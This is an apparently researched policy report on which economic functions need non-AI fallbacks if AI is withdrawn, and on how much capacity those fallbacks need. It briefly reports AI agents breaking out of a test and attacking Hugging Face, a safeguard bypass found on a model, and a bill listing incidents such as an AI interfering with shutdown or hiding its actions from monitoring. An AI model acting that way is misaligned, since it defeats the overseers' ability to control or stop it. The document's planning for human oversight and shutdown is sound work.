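# Which economic functions need a fallback if AI is withdrawn, and how much capacity the fallback must have

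## What a fallback for AI is, and why some functions may need one

A fallback for AI is the people, equipment, stocks, simpler software and procedures that keep an essential service going after someone removes AI from it. Governments and companies have long planned for the loss of power, buildings and computers. In this work, called continuity planning, they decide which activities must carry on in an emergency, and how. Planning for the loss of AI is newer, and it differs because somebody may cause the loss on purpose.

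A water utility might rely on one AI system to control when each pump runs, another to check pressure readings for leaks, and a third to order chlorine and other treatment chemicals. A regulator might then require the utility to stop using all three by the end of the day.

The utility is invented, but its parts have real counterparts. *WaterAdmin* (2026) describes AI agents that run a community's water distribution. In EPANET, a water network simulator, the agents steadied pressure and used less energy. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) calls AI-driven leak detection mature and cites pilots in which a computer model of the network reached 94.2 percent detection accuracy and cut losses by 15 percent. Xylem, a water technology company, reports that the Hampton Roads Sanitation District in Virginia, which runs 14 wastewater plants, has piloted generative AI for power use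 and chemical dosing.

### The terms, on this case

The regulator's order is a withdrawal, which means the deliberate or forced removal of AI from the functions that use it, by its maker, its user or a government. A function is something the economy must keep delivering, in this case drinking water at the tap, whichever firm, plant or software delivers it.

A fallback plan should be for a function, such as supplying drinking water, but it is easy to plan for a sector, an asset or a firm instead. The water sector also includes sewage removal, which the same order to withdraw AI might not affect. A treatment plant is an asset, and a city can lose one and still have enough drinking water if the other plants make up the flow. The supply can also fail when every plant is in working order, because nobody on the night shift knows which pumps to start. The utility is a firm, and some of its work,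 such as sending bills, can wait a month.

*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) finds the same split in financial regulation. Rules on trustworthy AI apply to the model or system, while rules on operational resilience concern whether the service survives a disruption. A bank with a fair, accurate, well-documented model can pass every test of trustworthy AI and still have no way to operate without the model.

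Some invented figures show how the remaining terms fit together. Suppose the utility normally delivers 250 litres per person per day, and staff working from paper schedules can deliver 150. The degraded capacity of this fallback, meaning the share of normal output it can deliver, is 60 percent. Suppose also that planners will accept no less than 100 litres during withdrawal. That is the minimum service level. The function is withdrawable, because AI can come out without service falling below the minimum. In general:

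degraded capacity × normal output ≥ minimum service level

With these numbers the fallback needs a degraded capacity of at least 40 percent, and it has some margin. It must meet this condition on every day of the planning period, which is how long it has to maintain the minimum. If tired staff and shrinking chemical stocks reduce delivery to 80 litres in the third week, the function is withdrawable for two weeks but not for a month.

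The removal itself leaves tasks unfinished. The ordering system may have a chlorine delivery half arranged when the regulator's deadline passes. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) notes that other systems may still carry out instructions an AI agent issued before it stopped. Water Online's *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task* makes the point for utilities in its title. So the fallback includes a person who goes through what the AI left unfinished.

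### How withdrawal differs from an outage

An ordinary outage is an accident, and the plan is to restore the same system. A utility's staff cope for a few hours while engineers replace the server or repair the cable.

AI may be withdrawn by choice rather than lost through an accident. Whoever orders the withdrawal can give notice or shut systems down in stages, but must also weigh the damage beforehand and accept responsibility for it.

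A withdrawal can also affect every user at once, as in June 2026, when Anthropic withdrew two models from all customers to comply with a US export-control order. A utility whose pump control fails for a local reason can borrow operators from the next town, but if that town relied on the same withdrawn model, it needs its operators to run its own pumps.

A withdrawal could also last longer than an outage. Three days' spare chlorine is a sensible precaution against an outage, but a withdrawal might last until investigators understand what went wrong with a model, which could take more than three days.

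The hardest problem for existing plans is that the order may forbid the usual remedy, a standby copy. A copy of the pump scheduler in a second data centre protects well against a fire in the first, but it can't be used if the order covers the scheduler wherever it runs. A useful backup therefore has to be independent of whatever failed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a failure-mode analysis of catastrophic AI risk, adds that extra copies of a hazardous process can make it harder to interrupt.

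### From dependence to lost control

Why should this concern anyone who worries about AI risk, as opposed to the reliability of water supplies? The argument has four premises:

1. Essential functions come to rely on AI.
2. Removing the AI then causes serious harm.
3. Those with the authority to stop it therefore hesitate or refuse.
4. So formal control can remain in place while practical control is lost.

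**Do essential functions rely on AI?** Water services mostly do not yet. WaterWorld's *The State of Asset Management in Water & Wastewater* (2026), a survey of 100 professionals, describes AI adoption as almost nonexistent, although it covers the upkeep of pipes and plant more than daily operation. The American Water Works Association's *State of the Water Industry Report* describes utilities as "cautiously exploring" the technology.

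But a planner also has to consider how much control the designs eventually give to AI. *AI-Driven Framework for Adaptive Water Network Management with Proof-of-Concept Implementation* (2026) proposes a system for Jordan in which an AI agent can close valves, change pump speeds and isolate zones. In the first phase, the system only sends alerts to operators. In the second, the agent recommends actions for approval, and in the third it controls the network under human oversight. A utility on that path can keep its manual procedures at little cost during the first phase, when staff still use them every day. Rebuilding them after the third phase would cost much more.

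Other sectors are further along. Shelby cites a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, published in November 2024, in which around three quarters of UK financial firms already used AI. The survey does not show how many of those firms could manage without it. But firms can also rely on AI without recording it, since Shelby observes that AI often enters inside a purchased product, below the level at which a firm lists its services. The first premise is therefore a forecast for water, but at least partly true of finance already.

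Withdrawing AI would often cost money without doing serious harm. *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations* lists energy savings in pump scheduling as one benefit of AI. A utility that lost those savings would pay more for electricity but deliver the same water, as long as someone could still schedule the pumps.

The harm from withdrawing AI becomes serious where the older way of working no longer exists. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) quotes a scenario in which AIs disrupt energy systems, nations pull AI out of critical infrastructure, and public services degrade. It puts the cost at $2.26 trillion, the midpoint between 5 and 15 percent of electricity demand going unmet for three months across the EU and the United States. That figure covers the blackouts without separating out what the withdrawal would add. It indicates the stakes when electricity fails,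 but it is not evidence of how likely withdrawal is to cause such a failure.

Many firms have backups on paper, but Shelby argues that a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control. By that standard, human operators count only if the firm still employs them, they can still do the work without AI, and they practise it often enough. Perez examined the American continuity rules for health data, the electricity grid and banks, and found that they cover emergency operation, incident response and recovery, but do not require the capacity to deliver the service without AI.

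The other objection is that one AI provider can replace another. Shelby's three grades of dependence help to show when this works:

- A dependence is substitutable if another model or provider can take over with acceptable effort and in acceptable time.
- It is degradable if a reduced path without AI exists, such as a manual process or a fixed set of rules.
- It is irreducible if there is no other path, and losing the AI means losing the service.

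If a regulator bans one company's model, a user whose dependence is substitutable can switch to another. That helps much less if the order covers a whole class of models or if the alternatives share a supplier. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that the United States and China hold about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier AI (the most capable models), and that almost every other state reaches such models through online interfaces and cloud services. A utility outside those two countries might have contracts with three providers and lose access to all of them because of one foreign government's decision.

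Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects the authorities to hesitate to withdraw AI. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett argues that the most visible harms of restraining AI development grow as the economy, the military and daily life come to depend on AI, even where the risks of carrying on are larger. Barnett rates this dependence as difficult to reverse. California legislators showed the same concern in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Perez notes that the bill would have made developers consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

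Under Barnett's proposal, a government could prohibit the training of more powerful models and leave the existing ones running, so the water utility would be unaffected. That works while the models already in use are safe. Once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, Barnett thinks governments would have to monitor its use as well, and if states did not trust the monitoring, the last resort would be to switch off the chips. Fallbacks matter for such a shutdown, and much less for a limit on training.

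There is little direct evidence that operators hesitate to stop an AI system when a service depends on it. Perez had two language models code 1,213 incidents of AI harm, and in about 80 percent of them nothing stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but absent, the coding records only whether legal authority or technical capacity was missing, so it doesn't show how often operators held back for this reason. For now the third premise rests on reasoning about incentives that seems sound, but nobody has measured how often such hesitation occurs.

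**Do humans remain in control if withdrawing AI would cause harm?** A sceptic could accept everything so far and still say that humans remain in control, because the regulator can order the utility to withdraw AI, the utility can obey, and both will act if the danger is bad enough.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This definition does not fully settle whether humans still have that ability, because much depends on what "reliably" means. An authority that will shut a model down only when the alternative is plainly worse has some ability to do so, but will tend to use it late.

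Sienicki and Sienicki trace the problem to an assumption behind the off switch, that people can interrupt a dangerous system without creating a greater hazard. They write that an organisation may keep its legal authority and physical access yet find it increasingly hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. They think it can "reduce the cost of interruption" if it has a separate backup, keeps staff who still know the work and has rehearsed the changeover. Their analysis is conceptual and includes no measurements, but some simple arithmetic supports the claim.

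Let H be the harm if a dangerous system keeps running, W the harm of withdrawing it, and p the probability that it is dangerous. Assume that withdrawal would avert H entirely. Withdrawal then does less harm on average when p × H exceeds W, which is when p exceeds W/H. If H is 100 and W is 40, the regulator needs to be more than 40 percent sure of the danger before acting. A fallback that cuts W to 10 reduces that threshold to 10 percent. Early evidence about a misbehaving system is likely to be partial, so the lower threshold could decide whether the regulator acts on the first warning or waits for more evidence. The fallback also limits the damage if the warning turns out to be false.

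Independent fallback capacity is only one of six things on which the capacity to intervene depends, according to Sienicki and Sienicki. The other five are the ability to locate the process, the ability to observe what it does, the authority to act, the ability to isolate the process, and how far important functions depend on it. For example, a city that can run its pumps well by hand gains little from this if nobody notices that the scheduler has gone wrong. Sienicki and Sienicki give no weights for the six factors and no formula for combining them.

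### The two decisions, and the order of work

A planner who accepts the argument has to decide which functions must be able to run without AI, and what level of service each fallback must provide and for how long. Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities should owe the people they serve a defined minimum during an AI-related interruption, set sector by sector and sufficient to triage patients, authorise payments or maintain water supplies. The main dispute in the field is whether a minimum is enough or a fallback should match what the AI delivered. Both decisions draw on the same budget, so a longer list of functions leaves less to spend on each.

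The work goes most easily in this order:

1. Choose the case to plan for: which AI goes, how suddenly, and for how long.
2. Take the official lists of critical infrastructure and restate their entries as functions.
3. Cut the list by time to harm, meaning how long after a function stops serious and lasting harm begins, and by how bad that harm is.
4. Find where each remaining function depends on AI, and grade the dependence.
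5. Set a minimum service level and a planning period for each, in units that somebody can measure, such as litres, megawatts or transactions.
6. Check the fallbacks against one another, because pumps need electricity and repair crews need telephones.
7. Test that the capacity exists, and establish who has the power to require it.

The withdrawal case comes first because a fallback built to last three days may be useless if AI is gone for three months. Harm comes before dependence because dependence can change much faster. A single software update can change how much a utility relies on AI, while the time people can go without water hardly changes from year to year.

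## Choosing the case to plan for: which AI is lost, how suddenly and for how long

The water utility in the opening example can work from paper schedules for two weeks before its deliveries fall below the minimum. Whether this fallback is good enough depends on which AI is withdrawn and for how long. If a regulator bans one company's model for six weeks, the utility can run its pump scheduler on another company's model and deliver as much water as usual. If the order covers every kind of machine learning, the paper schedules are enough for a ten-day withdrawal but not for a six-week one.

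The list of functions depends on the withdrawal too. Sending bills can wait a month, so a planner preparing for ten days without AI would leave it off. After six months without billing, the utility might have no money for chlorine. A planner therefore has to settle the case before choosing functions or levels, and the case has four variables:

- scope, or which AI systems users lose
- notice, or how long users have between hearing of the withdrawal and losing the AI
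- duration, or how long it is before they can use the AI again
- what else they lose with it, such as cloud computing, the internet or the vendor's staff

Other things that a fallback depends on may be lost along with AI. If a government withdraws AI because AI agents are attacking computer networks, operators may also have to disconnect from the internet, and any fallback that needs remote access will then fail. Vendors' engineers may be hard to reach, because all the customers who lose the same product on the same day will call the same support desk, and the engineers may have lost the AI tools they work with.

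### A ladder of scope

The table runs from the narrowest withdrawal to the widest.

| What users lose | What still counts as a fallback | What no longer helps |
|---|---|---|
| One provider's model | Another provider's model, or an older one from the same provider | A second copy of the model, or another vendor's product that runs on it |
| All models of one class, such as the most capable | Less capable models from any provider | A rival's equally capable model |
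| All large general-purpose models | Small models built for one task, ordinary software, people | Any chatbot or general AI agent, even on the user's own computers |
| All machine learning, including small forecasting models inside control systems | People and fixed rules | Any software that learned its behaviour from data |
| AI together with the data centres that host it | People, and fixed rules running on equipment at the site | Anything in the cloud, including ordinary software and records |

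A fixed rule might start the second pump when the water in the tank falls below three metres. An engineer can write and check this rule, and a simple controller beside the pump can carry it out. A forecasting model trained on ten years of meter readings may do the job better, because it can fill the tank before the morning peak in demand. But an order banning all machine learning would remove the model.

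It is hard to know in advance which models a restriction will cover. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a US official said in June 2026 that any model at least as capable as Anthropic's Mythos would have to go through the administration. Perez recounts that OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request. A restriction on one company can therefore spread to its closest rivals. A user whose backup is a rival's best model could lose both, so a weaker model is a safer backup if it can do the work.

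It is hard to think of a danger that would justify a government ban on a pump forecaster. But a utility might still have to switch its forecaster off, either because it can't tell in time which of its purchased products contain a large model or because it suspects that an AI agent has tampered with the smaller models the agent maintained. Data centres would most likely be lost through the last resort that Barnett describes, switching off the chips. How much ordinary software would also be lost depends on whether it shares buildings, power or networks with the AI.

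A fallback for a wide withdrawal usually works for a narrower one too, since people who can run pumps from paper can do so whichever AI model is lost. A contract with a second AI provider costs less than keeping trained operators and delivers more water, but it fails if the withdrawal order covers that provider as well. It makes sense to have both the contract and the operators for a lifeline function, one whose loss endangers life within hours or days or stops most other functions. A water utility can use the second provider when the order allows it, but should set its minimum service level by what people and fixed rules can sustain. A function that can wait a few weeks may need only the contract.

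### The withdrawal of June 2026

Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* (2026) describes the events of June 2026 as the first time a government blocked access to a live foundation model (a large general-purpose model). Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on Tuesday 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. Axios reports that on Thursday evening Amazon told officials it had found a way around the safeguards.

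Accounts differ on how much notice Anthropic received. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and would not give details of the threat. The formal order arrived by letter at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. That was about nine hours after the phone call and less than five after the letter. Anthropic's customers heard from the company only after the letter came, on a Friday evening.

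The order barred only foreign nationals from using the models, whether inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* explains that under US export law, giving a foreign national access inside the country counts as an export to that person's home country. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore suspended both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover. A notice from Amazon's cloud service, which IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces, says that Anthropic asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions.

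The government never published the order. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department sent it by letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies a 2018 export-control law as the most likely basis. That law lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence, so planners can't count on a public consultation or a published rule to warn them.

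Access came back in stages:

- On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a selected group, which Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts at over 100 US companies and federal agencies.
- On 30 June it lifted the export controls.
- On 1 July Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's own platforms.
- Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft got it back soon after that, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

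Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, and Anthropic added a filter before restoring it. In over 99 percent of cases the filter blocks the technique Amazon reported, but it also flags harmless coding requests more often than before. The service passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A utility would need to test the changed service before letting it control pumps, so its fallback has to keep running after the withdrawal officially ends.

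The documented effects on users are small. Requests to Fable 5 through Netlify, a web-hosting company, began to fail on 13 June, according to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026). Netlify marked the incident as resolved two days later, more than two weeks before the model returned. Cosmic, a software vendor, reports in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* (2026) that its customers' agents moved automatically to Opus 4.8.

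Government bodies lost more, because some had been relying on Mythos. Parts of the US National Security Agency lost Mythos 5, though the agency may have kept earlier versions, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* reports that Cisco and the industrial-security firm Dragos kept an earlier preview of Mythos, while Anthropic told the EU's cybersecurity agency, which it had invited to join Glasswing, that the agency would not get access. Asia Business Daily's *Export Controls on Mythos Impact Korea's Project Glasswing Participation* reports that Korean officials were still trying to establish the facts two days after the order.

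None of these accounts mentions an interruption to water, power, payments or any other essential service. This is only weak evidence that withdrawal is harmless. Gartner points out that the impact was limited because Fable 5 had been live for only three days. Nobody had yet had time to dismiss the staff or scrap the software it might have replaced. All of Anthropic's other models also kept running, so most users needed only an older model as a fallback.

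Even that may be unavailable in a larger withdrawal if everyone moves to the same substitute. IsDown logged repeated errors on Opus 4.8 in the days after the suspension. Nothing in the log links these errors to the suspension, but a planner should still ask a backup provider how much capacity it has reserved.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would let a government order

In July 2026 US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, a bill to create a dedicated power to stop AI systems. Their summary, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), gives the June withdrawal as one reason for the bill, saying that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law". According to *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026), the bill was still in the House Homeland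 Security Committee at the end of November, and Lieu wanted it passed before this Congress ends in early January. If it doesn't pass by then, a member will have to reintroduce it.

U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to AI systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing, at US cloud prices. The company must offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred outside testing. Such incidents include:

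- an AI system interfering with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- a system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The listed options are to stop the model running, end all users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, or shut the system down. Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

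Gentler measures appear in a different part of the bill, which requires the Secretary to consider a graduated set of responses when writing the rules on what companies must be able to do. These responses include throttling the model (slowing it or limiting access to it), disabling one of its capabilities, and moving operations that depend on it to a backup system or an earlier version. An order might still call for one of these, since the bill says only that orders "may include" the harsher options. But a planner can't assume that a slowdown will come before a shutdown.

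When writing the rules, the Secretary must also consider the risk that such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure, but the bill does not repeat this duty for individual orders. An official could therefore comply with the bill and still order a shutdown without first finding out which waterworks would lose their pump schedules.

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown and to consider critical infrastructure. H.R. 9917 puts the duty to consider infrastructure on the Secretary instead. A developer can see which accounts use its model, but often not what those accounts control. The Department of Homeland Security could find out more easily because it already works with infrastructure operators. Neither bill would give a utility a fallback, since the duties fall on AI companies and officials.

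Each order under H.R. 9917 would go to one company, so losing a whole class of models would take several orders or some other law. The bill applies to companies that offer AI to others, so a utility running a downloaded model on its own computers could probably keep using it. SB 1047's shutdown duty also did not cover copies outside the developer's control. A local copy is therefore a fallback against an order to the provider, but not against a ban on using the model.

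The bill might not have covered the June case. Amazon's researchers had found a way around a safeguard, which fits none of the four kinds of incident well, and Fable 5 was three days old, so it had no revenue from the previous year. The Secretary could redefine which companies and systems count. But even if Congress passes the bill, another withdrawal could begin with a private letter on a Friday afternoon, because the bill leaves export law in place.

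The bill also would not guarantee users any notice. A company under an order would have to tell them "as soon as practicable", which could be after the model stopped. A sensible plan therefore assumes no notice and relies at first on the staff on shift and the supplies in stock.

### How long to plan for

A fallback that only has to last hours can use the people and stocks already on site, and most office work can wait. Over weeks, the utility needs enough trained people to cover every shift with time off, and regular deliveries of chemicals. Over months, equipment breaks, staff leave, and postponed maintenance begins to matter. Demand also changes with the season, so a fallback that copes in March may fail in July.

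There is little evidence on how long withdrawals last. The one observed case lasted 19 days, but nobody knew at the start how long it would last. On the first day, Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said it was working to restore access as soon as possible.

The time needed to investigate an incident also suggests how long a model might stay switched off. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI published its first account on 21 July and its technical report on 26 August, 36 days later. The first account described a single system malfunctioning. The later reports, Perez notes, found that around 1,200 agents had been communicating and 700 of them had joined the attack. A government that kept a model off until it understood such an incident would have waited at least five weeks, and repairs might have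 taken longer.

The review procedure in the AI Kill Switch Act would also add time. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. If the Secretary did not answer, the request would count as refused. The order would stay in force throughout. A company whose request was refused could then file in a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. The first review could therefore end within a week, but a court case could run for months. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no test for lifting one. Such gaps are common in AI governance instruments. Perez surveyed forty of them in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found that none fully sets out when operation may resume.

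So the planner has to allow for a withdrawal with no known end. The fallback should still be temporary, because it uses up chemical stocks, overtime and the goodwill of retired operators who have come back to help. If AI is not coming back, the utility needs to rebuild the function to work normally without it, and the fallback has to last until that is done. Rebuilding would mean hiring and training permanent staff, installing simpler control software and perhaps adding storage tanks so that pump timing matters less.

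The planning period is then the shorter of two times:

planning period = the smaller of (longest withdrawal planned for) and (time to decide to rebuild + time to rebuild)

Suppose a utility would take two weeks to decide that it must rebuild, and 20 weeks to train operators and change its controls. To cover an open-ended withdrawal, it needs a fallback that lasts 22 weeks. A second utility that kept its old control software would take the same two weeks to decide but only four to bring the software back, so its fallback needs to last six weeks. Spending money to make a function quicker to rebuild therefore reduces how long its fallback must last.

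A planner with no estimate of the rebuilding time can reasonably start with three months for a lifeline function. This is much longer than the 19 days of June 2026 and the five weeks of the Hugging Face investigation, and it leaves about a month after the deadline for going to court. It is also within the "weeks to months" assumed in CI Fortify, official guidance for infrastructure operators. The figure is a judgement based on very few cases, and a planner who finds that rebuilding would take longer should extend the period to match.

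The plan should also set the date on which rebuilding starts if AI has not returned. Otherwise managers will be tempted to wait, because the model might come back any day. A utility that starts rebuilding after two weeks instead of eight needs resources for six fewer weeks of fallback operation.

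## Starting from the official lists of critical infrastructure

After settling the withdrawal case, the planner has to identify the functions that might have to run without AI. The planner can start from the lists of essential services and sites that governments have kept for more than 25 years. These lists need adapting, because officials drew them up to decide what to protect from terrorists, storms and hackers.

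### How the United States moved from assets to functions

In 1998 a directive from President Clinton defined critical infrastructure as systems "essential to the minimum operations of the economy and government". That wording suits fallback planning because it raises the question of what the minimum is. Congress dropped the reference to a minimum after the attacks of September 2001. The statute it passed that year, still in force, covers physical or virtual systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that losing them would have a "debilitating impact on security, national economic security, national public health or safety".

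The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) traces the idea of critical infrastructure to the period between the world wars, when American and British military theorists speculated that bombing an enemy's industry might bring an easy victory. During the Second World War, Allied planners looked for the few factories whose destruction would cripple the enemy's economy, but had trouble finding them. Even successful raids often achieved less than the planners hoped because the rest of the economy adapted, which shows that how critical an asset is depends on how hard it is to replace.

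The US government sorts critical infrastructure into 16 sectors: chemicals, commercial facilities, communications, critical manufacturing, dams, the defence industry, emergency services, energy, financial services, food and agriculture, government facilities, health care, information technology, nuclear power and materials, transport, and water and wastewater. Most of these are industries. The commercial facilities sector, for example, includes shops and hotels, and a planner can't tell from its name what the economy must keep delivering.

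Early attempts to list individual assets went badly. The national database grew from 160 assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, including petting zoos and water parks. San Francisco entered its light rail system as one asset, while New York entered each subway station separately. In 2007 Congress required quality controls and a separate, classified list of the assets whose loss would cause a national or regional catastrophe. By May 2021 this list had 1,404 entries, 88 of them in the top tier.

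Even the shorter list drew criticism. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, examined the programme that produces it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, runs the programme to identify the assets most in need of protection, and officials use the list when awarding preparedness grants to states. Nine of the 12 CISA officials interviewed for the audit and all ten infrastructure stakeholders questioned the programme's relevance and usefulness. Stakeholders complained that the list did not reflect cyberattacks, which they saw as one of their most common threats. The list was also going out of date, because no more than 14 of the 56 states and territories had sent updates in any year since 2017.

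CISA has since added cyberattacks to the scenarios that states can use when they nominate an asset. That addresses the complaint about threats, but a list of assets still doesn't show whether a service would continue. In January 2019, on the coldest day of the year, a fire at a small gas pumping station in rural Michigan led the governor to ask residents to turn down their heating to keep the whole distribution system from collapsing. A planner who started from the need to heat homes would have had reason to look at that station, however minor it seemed as an asset.

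### The 55 National Critical Functions

In 2019 CISA published a list of 55 National Critical Functions, divided into four groups. It defined them as government and private-sector functions so vital that their "disruption, corruption, or dysfunction" would have a debilitating effect on what the 2001 statute protects. The word "corruption" is useful in applying this definition to AI because it covers a service that keeps running but gives wrong results.

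| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Connect | 9 | Operate core communications networks; provide positioning, navigation and timing services, such as GPS |
| Distribute | 9 | Transmit electricity; transport cargo and passengers by rail |
| Manage | 24 | Provide medical care; manage wastewater; conduct elections |
| Supply | 13 | Generate electricity; supply water; produce food |

This list is the best official starting point for a fallback plan, because most of its entries already name something that people receive.

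CISA also intended to rank the functions. Its *National Critical Functions* sets out a plan to analyse the risks with industry and put the results in a tiered register. Each entry would pair a function with a scenario, such as water supply with a hurricane, and CISA would then consider how great the risk was and how ready government and industry were to act on it together. This kind of ranking helps an agency decide where to spend its effort, but it doesn't show which functions people can least do without. Water supply could rank low because the pipes are in good condition, even though people would need water within days if it failed.

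CISA also broke each function down into its parts. Supplying water, for instance, depends on public water systems, which depend on treatment plants. By the end of 2021 the agency had identified 3,319 sub-functions across the 55 functions, according to *Status Update on the National Critical Functions* by Kolasky (2021), who then ran CISA's risk centre. The update suggests that one way to identify risks is to ask what level of performance a function must achieve, which is close to the question fallback planning has to answer. It offers two sample thresholds for electricity, which are more than $500 million in lost business, or 100,000 customers without power for more than 48 hours. The second includes a quantity and a time, as a minimum service level must, but it marks the point at which officials should worry about a blackout. A grid operator could not use it to work out how many megawatts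 to keep supplying. The update does not set a minimum service level for any of the 55 functions.

Most of the infrastructure stakeholders GAO interviewed were uninvolved in CISA's work on the functions, unaware of it or unsure of its goals, and some could not see where their own organisation fitted in. CISA replied that it had designed the functions for national analysis, and that people with local responsibilities were the least likely to know them. GAO asked CISA to write down its goals and strategies for the functions, but CISA had not done so as of July 2025.

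### The US position since 2025

The federal government has since begun to hand this work to the states. In March 2025 President Trump ordered a review of national policy on infrastructure and preparedness, and called for state and local governments to take a larger role. He also told the Department of Homeland Security to propose changes to the National Critical Functions. That month the department ended the legal framework under which companies and officials had confidentially discussed weaknesses. Press reports in early 2026 said a replacement was being prepared.

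The order called for a new resilience strategy by June 2025 and a national risk register by December 2025. In February 2026 the Congressional Research Service could find neither. The administration had also asked Congress to cut the budget line that supports CISA's risk centre, the office responsible for the functions, from $134 million to $36 million. In March 2026 the House passed a bill that would give CISA as a whole $2.6 billion, more than the administration had requested.

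CISA has lost roughly a third of its staff (McKay 2026, *Who’s Going to Protect America’s Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?*). In October the agency began a year-long review of its services (DiMolfetta 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*). A state or utility can still use the list of 55 functions, but it should keep its own copy and expect to maintain it without much federal help.

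### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive (2022/2557) similarly shifted the focus from assets to essential services, meaning those crucial for vital societal functions, economic activities, public health and safety, or the environment. The law it replaced dealt with individual installations in energy and transport. The directive covers 11 sectors: energy, transport, banking, financial market infrastructure, health, drinking water, wastewater, digital infrastructure, public administration, space and food. In 2023 the European Commission added a list of services in each sector, such as drinking water distribution and district heating. The list is not exhaustive, so member states can add their own.

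Each member state then identifies the organisations that provide these services, which the directive calls critical entities. It had until 17 July 2026 to do so. An organisation qualifies if an incident would have a "significant disruptive effect" on an essential service, and the state judges this by six criteria:

- how many users rely on the service the organisation provides
- how far other listed sectors depend on that service
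- how severe the effects of an incident could be, and how long they could last
- the organisation's market share
- the area an incident could affect, including across borders
- how important the organisation is for keeping the service at a sufficient level, given the alternatives available

The third and sixth criteria are the most useful for fallback planning. A planner could apply the sixth to AI by asking whether the service would stay at a sufficient level if the organisation had to work without AI. But the directive leaves the numbers to member states and doesn't define a "sufficient level" in litres or megawatts. Its test also identifies organisations, so the planner still has to pick out the functions within each one.

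After a state identifies an entity as critical, the entity must assess its risks and take measures to withstand incidents and recover from them. Most of these duties do not apply to banks, financial market infrastructure or digital infrastructure, which other EU laws cover. A planner working on payments therefore also needs the financial rules.

The United Kingdom treats national infrastructure as critical if its loss or compromise would have a "major detrimental impact" on essential services, including through loss of life, or a significant impact on national security, defence or the functioning of the state. The definition covers processes and essential workers as well as physical assets, which is helpful for AI planning because an operator who can run pumps by hand may matter more during a withdrawal than any piece of equipment. Government departments decide what is critical in the sectors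 they oversee, and the government does not publish the list of individual sites. An outside planner can therefore use the UK's sectors and definition, but has to ask the department or the operator for anything more specific.

The UK recognised 13 sectors of critical national infrastructure until September 2024, when it gave data centres the same status. Ministers presented the change as protection against cyberattacks and IT failures. The new status makes a hospital less likely to lose its records in an outage, but it doesn't give the hospital a way to keep working if the government orders the shutdown of an AI system it uses in a data centre.

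### Adapting the lists to AI withdrawal

These lists help a planner avoid overlooking important functions. Someone who works in electricity may not think of wastewater, or of the satellite timing signals that keep telephone networks in step. But the lists have four weaknesses when used to plan fallbacks for the withdrawal of AI.

The official lists don't show how soon harm begins when a service stops, or how much of the service is enough. The 55 functions are unranked, so "supply water" has the same standing as "educate and train", even though schools close for weeks each summer. Elections can safely stop for most of the year, but not in the week of a vote. The Institute for Security and Technology has selected a narrower group of life-safety functions from the 55 in its *Fragile Foundations Sprint*.

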